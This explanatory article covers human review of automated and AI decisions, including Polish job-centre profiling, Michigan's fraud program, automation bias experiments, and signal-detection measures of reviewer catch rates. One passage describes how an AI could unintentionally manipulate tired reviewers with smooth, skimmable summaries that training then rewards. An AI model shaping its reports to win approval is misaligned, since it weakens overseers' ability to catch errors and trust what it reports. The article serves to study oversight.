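# Human review of AI decisions: automation bias, the cost of continuous review, and manipulation of reviewers

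## What it means to have a person review an AI's decisions

Human review of AI decisions means that a person, called the reviewer, checks an automated system's decisions and can change or stop them. Welfare offices, hospitals, banks and police forces use it, and so do the makers of AI products that act on a user's computer. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classifies as high-risk.

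Between 2014 and 2019, clerks at Polish job centres reviewed a computer's decisions about unemployed people. The computer scored each person on 24 data points, including age, gender, disability and interview answers, and assigned them to one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could apply for, and the third, which held about 30 percent of the unemployed, offered very little. A clerk could accept or refuse the result. Clerks overrode just under 1 in 100 results, according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Mostly they had no time to consider a case, and they also feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision.

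An override rate of 1 in 100 does not prove that the clerks reviewed badly, because a perfect reviewer would have produced the same rate if the computer had been right 99 times out of 100. Judging the clerks' review requires the catch rate, the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer stops or corrects, which a count of overrides does not give. But in the government's own evaluation, 44 percent of the local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed, so agreement with the results probably does not explain why the clerks accepted 99 of every 100.

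### Before, during and after

The Polish clerk was a human in the loop because the decision took effect only after a person approved it. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can step in, like the safety driver in a self-driving car. An auditor reviews decisions that have already taken effect. However, *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) counts anyone who can intervene in an individual decision as "in" the loop, including people whom other writers place "on" it. Because usage varies, it is safer to ask what the person can do, and when, than to rely on these labels.

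From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer program to look for benefit fraud. It later re-examined 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed, and official figures appear in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The program had decided 40,195 of these cases alone, and the agency reversed 85 percent of those findings. In the other 22,589, the program had flagged the case and an investigator had then taken it up, and the agency reversed 44 percent. The difference can't be attributed to human review alone, because the two groups contained different cases, and the harder or clearer ones may have gone to the investigators.

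A 44 percent reversal rate is terrible for findings that had passed through an investigator's hands. The audit did catch roughly 44,000 bad findings, but for some people it came almost four years late, and the state had to refund more than $20.8 million. The agency had stopped issuing computer-only findings in August 2015 and had trained staff make them instead, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

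The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind because it offers the last chance to act before harm occurs. That seems right for a single decision. But an auditor who reviews decisions afterward has no queue of waiting cases, and can compare thousands of decisions to find patterns that no single case reveals.

The timing of a review does not determine how the reviewer can affect the result. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three possibilities using oracle machines, a concept from computability theory. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question, and continue with the answer. Here the source is a person. A question is "real" if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs. In trivial monitoring, the program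 asks no real questions, and the person can only let it run or halt it. In endpoint action (a many-one reduction), it asks exactly one real question, at the very end, and returns the answer as its output. In involved interaction (a Turing reduction), it asks more than one, with no limit fixed in advance, so the person and program work out the result together. With a route planner, it is trivial monitoring if the driver gets one route to take or leave, endpoint action if the driver picks from several, and involved interaction if the planner consults the driver throughout.

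Chiodo and colleagues prefer the involved design, partly because each real question shows the person something of what the program is doing at that point. They concede that it is hard to tell which design a system has. A program can ask many questions and ignore the answers. On paper, the Polish clerk had the final say over the profile, which fits the endpoint design. Where the local office treated the computer as the decision-maker, the clerk was closer to a monitor who never stopped the program.

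Reviews also differ in how many decisions a person examines. Under full review, a person examines every decision closely enough to find an error in it, while under sampled review, a person examines only some, chosen at random or by risk. According to the legal magazine Counsel, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions samples by risk, using a model that scores claims for benefit advances and flags those above a threshold for staff to check. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by the campaigning lawyers at Foxglove, describes a different process for a fraud algorithm at the same department. A caseworker reviews every case the algorithm refers, without seeing the risk score, and receives a random mix of high and low scores. Hiding the score removes the easiest thing for the caseworker to defer to. But a person can handle every case without fully reviewing it, as the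 Polish clerks did.

### What review is for

Crootof and colleagues list nine jobs a lawmaker might want the person in the loop to do. Some are unflattering, such as absorbing blame or keeping a human employed. Four aims matter most for AI review, and they favor different designs.

The obvious purpose of human review is to catch errors. To do this, the reviewer needs the power to change the result, and it helps a great deal if they know something the system does not. For example, a program that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available. A physician can correct for that if they know the patient is a Jehovah's Witness, but not if they see only the program's inputs.

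Review can also protect the person affected by the decision, by having another person hear their case and give reasons. For this, the reviewer needs insight into how the system reached its decision. Crootof and colleagues point out that giving reasons does not strictly require the power to change the outcome, though few claimants would be satisfied with an explanation from someone who lacked that power.

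A third aim is to keep someone answerable for the decision. Holding the reviewer answerable is fair if they have the information, time and authority to make the decision. Otherwise, the reviewer is what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang called a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a system that others designed and bought. A reviewer only has to be present to serve that purpose, so this is the cheapest kind of review to set up.

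The last aim is to stop a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues something its makers or users did not want. A stop button may be enough for this, even if the reviewer cannot correct individual outputs. But the reviewer needs evidence that does not pass through the system, because a misaligned system's account of its own conduct is in doubt.

These aims can conflict. If supervisors hold a clerk to account for each override, the clerk will override less often and so correct fewer errors. Slowness is a drawback when the aim is to fix errors cheaply, but it is sometimes the aim itself. Crootof and colleagues, for example, mention human approval of individual trades as a way to slow high-frequency trading. An organisation that has not decided which aim it is pursuing cannot tell whether its reviewers are doing well.

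### Aviation, weapons, machine learning

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces today's "human in the loop" to several separate fields. In aviation and in the control rooms of chemical and power plants, the person was there to prevent harm and to take over when the automation failed. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the person authorises the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted that debate to focus on selecting and attacking targets. Crootof and colleagues object that this focus leaves out everyone who builds and runs the software that recommends the targets. In machine learning, the person labels or corrects outputs, and developers train the system on the corrections. Someone who uses an AI agent today fills all three roles at once, guarding against damage, authorising actions and, often without thinking about it, supplying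 training data.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote the classic account of what goes wrong when people monitor automated systems. Her five-page paper was about process control, but people who write about AI oversight still start from it.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers regard human operators as unreliable and try to automate as much of their work as possible. Operators keep the tasks that designers cannot work out how to automate. These tasks form an arbitrary collection, and in the typical plant they come down to watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

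Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots the target and has to keep correcting. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator performs like an inexperienced one. Takeovers also happen when something is already wrong, so they require more skill than usual.

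Knowledge goes the same way. People retrieve easily what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were living off the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills. (Evidence of skill loss among people who work with AI has since begun to appear.)

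An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no time to do so and must decide on minimal information.

Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a source of information for more than about half an hour when very little was happening there. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

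Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it does the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a human can, and does so faster, nobody can verify its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they look "acceptable", and if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear what basis the operator has for judging them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The final irony she describes is that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

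The half-hour limit probably does not carry over directly to a clerk or a doctor reviewing an AI, because a benefits officer, for example, handles one case after another rather than watching a quiet dial. Finding rare errors among many correct results is a similar problem, but not the same one. "Impossible task" is too strong as a general claim, since recognising a mistake is often easier than doing the work. A reviewer may spot that a letter contains the wrong person's income without being able to run the whole assessment. Her argument holds where checking is about as hard as deciding. Her remedies included a period of hands-on control in every shift, practice on simulators, and computers that decide by methods and at a pace the operator can follow, even at some loss of technical efficiency.

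### Out of the loop

An operator who only monitors a system loses situation awareness, the perception and understanding of whatever in the surroundings matters for the task, and then performs badly when the system hands over control. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The driver was at fault, but according to the EDPS, American crash investigators also faulted Uber's design for doing too little to keep her attention on the road.

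People can be paying attention and still misunderstand what a system is doing. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, attentive staff took actions that uncovered the reactor core, and it partly melted. An instrument showed a valve as closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water covered the core. Bainbridge had a related worry that automatic control can compensate for a developing fault so well that nobody sees the trend until it is past controlling. She wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously". AI systems that write fluent prose are poor at this because their wrong answers usually look just like right ones.

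### Opacity, and the move from scores to agents

A decision is opaque to a reviewer who cannot work out, with the information and time available, why the system reached it. Sometimes the cause is secrecy. Polish law gave unemployed people no right to learn how they were scored, although the method was simple, and the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, had to file freedom-of-information requests and go to court to get the rules published. In other cases the reviewer lacks the training to read the output, as was reportedly true of judges and police officers in the Basque Country who used a tool that scores the risk of partner violence.

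Publication and training can cure some kinds of opacity, but they do much less about the kind that comes from scale. Jenna Burrell, whom Crootof and colleagues quote, observed in 2016 that the number of features in a machine-learning classifier quickly grows beyond what a person can easily grasp. Even if a developer discloses every number inside such a model, the reviewer may still not know the reason for its decision.

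For a long time, reviewers had only one output to judge, such as a risk score. Even then, they paid more attention to some scores than to others. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the workers disregarded mid-range scores and attended to extreme ones.

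Language models produce pages of text or code instead of a score. There is often no single correct answer to compare this output with, and one page can contain dozens of claims, any of which the model may have invented.

Agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps by using tools and taking actions, are a bigger change. An agent may take hundreds of actions, such as searching, editing files, running programs and sending messages. Mitchell and colleagues describe a stream of plans, tool calls and intermediate results that appears faster than anyone can meaningfully read it. Many products deal with this by having the user approve individual actions. This causes approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as the requests repeat. It also splits the work into pieces that make little sense on their own. Deleting a folder may be harmless or disastrous depending on what came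 before, so whoever approves the 150th action needs to have kept track of the other 149. Bainbridge's operators came in early to build this kind of understanding.

Reviewers look for shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers who supervise coding agents tend to assume that the agent will follow its plan and that code is correct once it passes its tests. The agent's written reasoning is also an uncertain guide, since it does not always reflect what caused the action.

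### Three difficulties that feed each other

Reviewers tend to follow an automated system's output too readily and discount evidence against it. This tendency, called automation bias, appears in experiments with professionals as well as novices. It leads people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) and to miss problems that the system did not flag (an error of omission).

Real checking also takes a lot of time, and it can make performance worse. Crootof and colleagues warn that a system combining humans and machines can end up with "the worst of both worlds", where human slowness delays the machine and human bias makes its decisions less consistent. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by A. R. Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

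The system may also manipulate its reviewer, which here means influencing the reviewer's judgement by means that bypass or distort reasoning, whether or not the system intends it. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could happen without anyone planning it. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version, and tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training would favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These would make the next reviewer less careful. Each step has some support, but the paper presents the whole loop as a possibility and does not measure it.

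Fixing one of these difficulties in isolation tends to lead to another. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for validating the notices. But management set volume targets, and many employees passed the notices on without proper review. Cost pressure had led them to act as if they trusted the system blindly. More recently, companies using AI agents are tempted to give reviewers a summary written by the agent, because reading the full log takes too long. This saves time, but the reviewers then see only what the agent included.

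## Why reviewers accept decisions they cannot check

The Polish clerks and the Robodebt staff had little time to disagree and good reasons not to. But people also accept wrong output from a machine when nobody is hurrying them and evidence against it is on the screen. Psychologists began to measure this in flight simulations in the early 1990s, and researchers have since tested doctors, army cadets and thousands of online workers. The researchers' explanations overlap, and in a real office several usually apply at once.

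### Attention moves elsewhere

A person with several jobs has to leave some of them unwatched, and the natural one to leave is a job that a machine already does well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this on 40 people with a PC flight simulation. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to notice any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low, and for the others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

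After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability varied. Parasuraman and colleagues called this "complacency". When monitoring was their only task, people noticed the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was, so the failures can't have been hard to see. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found a similar pattern when they reviewed the research in 2016. People made more errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. The steady performance that buyers want from an AI system also leads people to stop checking it.

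In a 1999 paper, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 students to see whether people would have missed the same problems with no machine to rely on. Skitka describes the design in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Each student flew eight short simulated flights, with 100 events in all. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do, while the other half had only the gauges and a map. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were. The aid failed to announce six events, and on another six occasions it recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted.

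Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the six unannounced events (errors of omission), while students without it missed 3 percent. The aided students also followed 65 percent of the aid's wrong recommendations (errors of commission). Only one of them resisted all six, and almost a quarter followed every one. The students knew that the aid made mistakes but often didn't check it. On average they estimated its reliability at about 82 percent, when the true figure was 94 percent, so blind faith doesn't explain their errors.

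In a 2010 synthesis of research from aviation, medicine and the military, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both complacency and automation bias to the way people allocate limited attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). This explains omissions well, but is less able to explain commissions, where the aid's message points people to the relevant gauge. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues note in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) that automation bias also occurs in people who have only one task, which suggests that the difficulty of checking matters too.

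### Agreeing is less work

Accepting an answer takes almost no effort compared with checking it. Disagreeing can take even more effort than checking, because the reviewer may have to find the right answer, write a justification or start a correction procedure.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured the effect of requiring extra work from reviewers who reject an AI's answer. They paid 2,784 online workers to check figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Each worker saw ten tables, one at a time, and marked the accompanying figure as correct or incorrect. Half of the workers also had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect.

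Workers given the extra work objected less often, so they let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for workers without the extra work, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. Beck and colleagues emphasise the wrong figures that got through. It would be fairer to say that people given the extra work needed more doubt before they objected. That is harmful where a missed error has serious consequences, but it may be useful where reviewers object too readily.

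Laziness does not fully explain these errors. Beck and colleagues offered a 75-pence bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers, but it had no effect on accuracy. Workers spent as long on the figures they misjudged as on those they judged correctly, about 55 seconds. The bonus may have been too small to matter, but Beck and colleagues also think it possible that workers were already doing their best and that the task was hard.

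### The first number becomes an anchor

Once someone has a number in mind, their own estimate tends to land near it, which psychologists call anchoring. For advice, researchers measure the pull as a weight:

weight of advice = (final estimate − own first estimate) / (advice − own first estimate)

If a doctor first estimates 20 percent, sees an AI's estimate of 40 percent and settles on 30 percent, the weight given to the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

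Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In a statistical model of the second estimates, the experts' own earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Under a ten-second countdown, the weights were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. The AI's estimates influenced the experts less when they were poor, but still had some effect.

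Anchoring on a good estimate helps, and the experts' estimates were on average closer to the truth with the AI than without it, but some individual decisions got worse. One kind of DNA test requires a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. With the AI, 29 of 560 judgements moved from the wrong side to the correct one, and 38 moved the other way.

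Rosbach and colleagues count the 38 as automation bias, a rate of about 7 percent, and cite a review of other medical fields that found rates of 6 to 11 percent. Their own figure is probably too high, because experts vary a lot when they estimate tumour cells by eye, and nobody measured how many of these 28 experts would have changed sides on a second look without the AI.

The experts were more confident in their estimates when they had the AI, and the more confident they were, the more they relied on it. Those with more years of practice relied on it somewhat less.

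### Track record, authority and fluency

Reviewers who do not understand a decision judge it by what they can see, so they do not always accept it. In the emissions experiment, workers caught 82 percent of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31 percent of the errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules, although every screen included a summary of the rules. About four in five workers also rejected a figure that was correct for a reason a specialist would know.

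Reviewers rely partly on the system's track record, or what they believe it to be. Beck and colleagues showed some workers three correct figures from the AI first and others three wrong ones, expecting this to affect how much they trusted the rest. It made no difference. But among the 1,230 workers who had described their general attitude to AI in a survey a week earlier, those who were sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate overall. However, four of the seven figures that counted toward the results were wrong, which favoured suspicion. If the AI had been wrong only once in twenty cases, the same suspicion might well have done more harm than good.

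Reviewers also accept decisions because of the system's authority rather than its reasons. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which pilots received a false automated warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote in a questionnaire that such a warning was not enough on its own to justify a shutdown.

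Skitka's team thinks people treat computers as authorities and assume that computers are smarter than they are. Aviation Today suggests that the cause may instead be self-doubt. A pilot who has not followed events closely may assume that the computer has detected something he missed. That would fit Bainbridge's account of operators who have to step in without knowing what the plant is doing.

Language models explain their advice in fluent prose, which makes it seem more credible, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a 2025 trial of such advice in Pakistan. In the trial, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate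 AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases in the group with flawed advice and 90.5 percent in the other group. NEJM Clinician, a medical publication, reports that about 70 percent of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, and calls the danger a "fluency trap".

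That name may be right, but the researchers did not vary how fluent the advice was. They also had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the 20 hours of training helped. Because no group worked without advice, the 14 points combine the harm bad advice did with the benefit good advice would have brought.

### Responsibility feels shared

Working with a machine can feel like working in a team, and people tend to make less effort in teams. In Skitka's experiment, students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" also tended to follow more of its wrong recommendations (a correlation of 0.66). They answered this question after the flights, so some of them may have been making excuses for their mistakes.

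Adding a second person does not necessarily help. In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students who flew alone with 48 pairs in which both members had to monitor the instruments. The pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, so divided attention may be as good an explanation as loafing. Either way, an organisation that has two people sign off the same screen should not assume that this doubles its chance of catching an error.

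Fear of blame also encourages reviewers to accept decisions. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the outcome was the same. A reviewer who lets a machine's mistake pass can therefore expect to be judged less harshly than one who wrongly overrides it. The Polish clerks' fear of repercussions gave them a similar reason to accept the computer's result. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

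### Aversion and appreciation

People also reject machines that are right. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it does better than humans overall, an effect called algorithm aversion. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues described the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in which people take advice more readily from an algorithm than from a person. Rosbach and colleagues report that Logg's participants gave algorithmic advice a weight of about 0.45, while people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3.

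These findings conflict less than their names suggest, because aversion, as Dietvorst described it, sets in after people have watched an algorithm fail. Many reviewers never see a failure, because nobody tells them later which of their approvals were wrong. Self-confidence also matters. Rosbach and colleagues cite studies in which people followed automation more when they trusted it above their own judgement, and in which less experienced physicians were more willing to revise a diagnosis after a system disagreed. The reviewers most likely to ignore good advice are probably experts who have just seen the system make a bad mistake, and those most likely to follow bad advice are probably novices who have never seen it make one.

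Kahn and colleagues looked for both tendencies in one experiment. In May 2025, they showed pictures of aircraft to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, who had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

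The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 percent of these rounds, and the cadets did so in 3.9 percent. Both percentages understate the problem because the totals include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the public followed it an estimated 18.2 percent of the time, and the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time.

Kahn and colleagues cautiously credit the cadets' training. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. The description was uninformative in the experiment, because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, but it would be useful in most real settings. The two groups also differed in ways other than training. Before receiving any advice, the cadets got 77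 percent right in the practice rounds, compared with 52 percent for the public. They also took the survey three years later, after ChatGPT had become familiar. The researchers adjusted for the practice scores but could not adjust for the date.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure is doubtful because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, and keeping a right answer that the AI confirmed is not rejecting advice. The total number of rounds used to calculate the figure is almost exactly the number of easier rounds with any AI advice.

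The evidence that people can get too little from a good system is firmer in medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2024 randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. The doctors may have distrusted its answers or not known how to ask for them.

Rejecting correct output can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement.

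### Wrong advice from a colleague

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to Qazi and colleagues that wrong advice from a human colleague does the same harm as wrong advice from an AI. If so, "automation bias" is a misleading name for people's tendency to be swayed by advice, which is much older than automation.

The Pakistani trial cannot settle this, because none of its participants received advice from a human. The aircraft experiment is more useful because the researchers randomly assigned AI and human advisers. Members of the public changed their answers about one percentage point more often after advice from the AI than from the human analyst. The gap was less than half a point for the cadets, and neither difference was statistically significant. The differences were significant in the full survey of 9,000 adults from which the researchers drew their comparison group, but even very small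 effects can be significant in a sample that large. These figures include every change of answer, for better or worse, so they are evidence that the two kinds of adviser have similar influence, but only indirect evidence that they do similar harm.

The objection therefore looks largely right about how people take advice, and it may hold for omissions too. Skitka's students missed events because they relied on a machine to watch for them. A human lookout might have had the same effect, but Skitka compared the machine only with having no aid.

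A faulty model can mislead more people than a mistaken colleague can, because it can give the same wrong advice to every doctor who asks. Beck and colleagues cite evidence that people's errors are more systematic when they correct a machine's labels than when they do the labelling themselves. Still, the objection gives a hospital a better question to ask, which is whether a model misleads doctors more than their colleagues do. Doctors who don't consult a model will often consult each other.

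### When deference is reasonable

Reviewers are often right to defer to an AI. Suppose that an AI is right in 95 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, that a reviewer working alone would be right in 80, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree in about 23 cases, and the AI will be right in 19 of them. A reviewer who always insisted on their own view would introduce 19 errors to remove 4, so they should accept the AI's decision unless something in the case suggests that it is wrong.

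Something similar holds for numerical estimates. If two estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate way to combine them gives the advice this weight:

best weight = own error variance / (own error variance + adviser's error variance)

The error variance is the average squared error. Two equally accurate estimates should each get a weight of 0.5. If the AI's typical error is half the reviewer's, its error variance is a quarter as large, and its advice should get a weight of 0.8. By this standard, the pathologists' weight of 0.44 was close to right for an AI about as accurate as they were. Their mistake was to keep giving weight to the AI's estimates when they were poor.

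Even Skitka's students did better with their aid, handling an average of 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for those without it. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If their behavior had stayed the same as failures became more common, the aid would have remained worth having until it failed on about one event in five. This assumes that all errors are equally serious, which is rarely true outside a laboratory.

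The students' behaviour still counts as bias because they had better evidence in front of them. They knew the gauges and map were always right, and checking them would have exposed each wrong recommendation. The pathologists' 38 reversals are similar, because the pathologists had reached the right answer on their own at least two weeks earlier.

In other studies, the label is harder to justify. Nobody knows how many of the six cases the Pakistani doctors could have solved without help. Some of those who followed a planted error may have trusted a usually reliable source on a question they could not answer. The workers who checked emissions figures had the accounting rules on the screen, but many probably did not understand them well enough to apply them. A clerk who has no time to open the file cannot use the evidence in it.

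The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two reasons why people follow incorrect advice: they overlook signs of error, or they consider the system's judgement better than their own. Training can help somewhat when people overlook the signs. Students to whom Skitka explained errors of omission and commission beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 after the usual instructions, though they missed just as many unannounced events. Training helps much less when a reviewer has no signs to check and correctly believes that the system's judgement is better. It is then sensible for the reviewer to approve everything, but doing so catches no errors.

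## Measuring how many errors a reviewer catches

An approval rate, like the Polish clerks' override rate, does not show how well someone reviews. Users of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If 30 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, a user who refuses exactly those 30 has the same approval rate as one who refuses 30 at random, but the second user catches only about one dangerous request on average.

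Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, suspects from the 97 percent figure that many users approve requests by reflex. It also acknowledges that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing which requests users should have refused.

### Catch rate and false override rate

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions on benefit claims and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 20 of the wrong decisions and changes 28 of the 950 correct ones.

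catch rate = 20 / 50 = 40 percent

false override rate = 28 / 950 = 2.9 percent

Neither rate is enough without the other. A reviewer who rejected every decision would have a perfect catch rate and would be useless. The two rates also have very different denominators, which is easy to forget. A false override rate of 2.9 percent sounds harmless next to a catch rate of 40 percent, yet this reviewer spoiled more decisions than she repaired, because correct decisions were 19 times as common as wrong ones. (Whether the review was still worth having depends on how serious each mistake was.)

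Measuring the false override rate takes fairly little work, because a second person only has to re-examine the 48 decisions that the reviewer changed. The catch rate takes more work to measure, because the 30 errors she missed are among the 952 decisions she approved, and a second person who re-examined 100 of those at random would expect to find about three.

### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

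A reviewer can have a low catch rate because she can't tell wrong decisions from correct ones, or because she can but objects only when she is very sure. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that the reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each decision is, and objects when that impression passes a threshold. Wrong decisions look more suspicious on average, but some correct decisions look more suspicious than some wrong ones.

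Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression of a wrong decision and that of a correct one, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve (spreadsheets call it NORM.S.INV). It gives 0 for 50 percent, −0.25 for 40 percent and −1.89 for 2.9 percent. The reviewer's sensitivity is therefore −0.25 + 1.89, or about 1.64. A value of 0 would mean she was guessing. A value of 1.64 means she would pick out the wrong decision about 88 percent of the time if she saw it side by side with a correct one.

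Now suppose her manager tells her to object whenever she has doubts, and her false override rate rises to 10 percent. If her sensitivity stays the same, her catch rate rises to 64 percent. She catches 12 more errors and wrongly overrides 67 more correct decisions. A campaign for "more vigilance" may have only this effect, and anyone who looked only at the catch rate would call it a success. To raise her sensitivity, she needs something that helps her tell errors from correct decisions, such as more time or a document she did not have before.

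The formula for d′ assumes that a reviewer's impressions of wrong decisions vary as much as their impressions of correct ones. This may not be true, so d′ is a rough figure, but it still helps in interpreting experiments. For example, the online workers who checked emissions figures probably raised their threshold for objecting when each objection required extra work.

### The prevalence effect

As errors become rarer, people miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, in which a person looks for a target among other objects. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first examined it in 2005, with an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence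 effect*.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a clinic's ordinary workload. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the readers missed 30 percent of the cancers there, but only 12 percent of the same cancers in a session where cancer was common.

A type of error can be rare even when errors in general are not. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which people playing a baggage-screening game looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. A benefits office might therefore measure a good overall catch rate even though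 its reviewers miss nearly every case of one unusual mistake.

When targets are rare, people find fewer of them, but they also raise fewer false alarms and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Much of this effect looks like a change in the threshold for reporting a target. *XRIndex*, which describes a test for choosing baggage screeners, likewise reports that rarity appears to shift the threshold without changing sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets.

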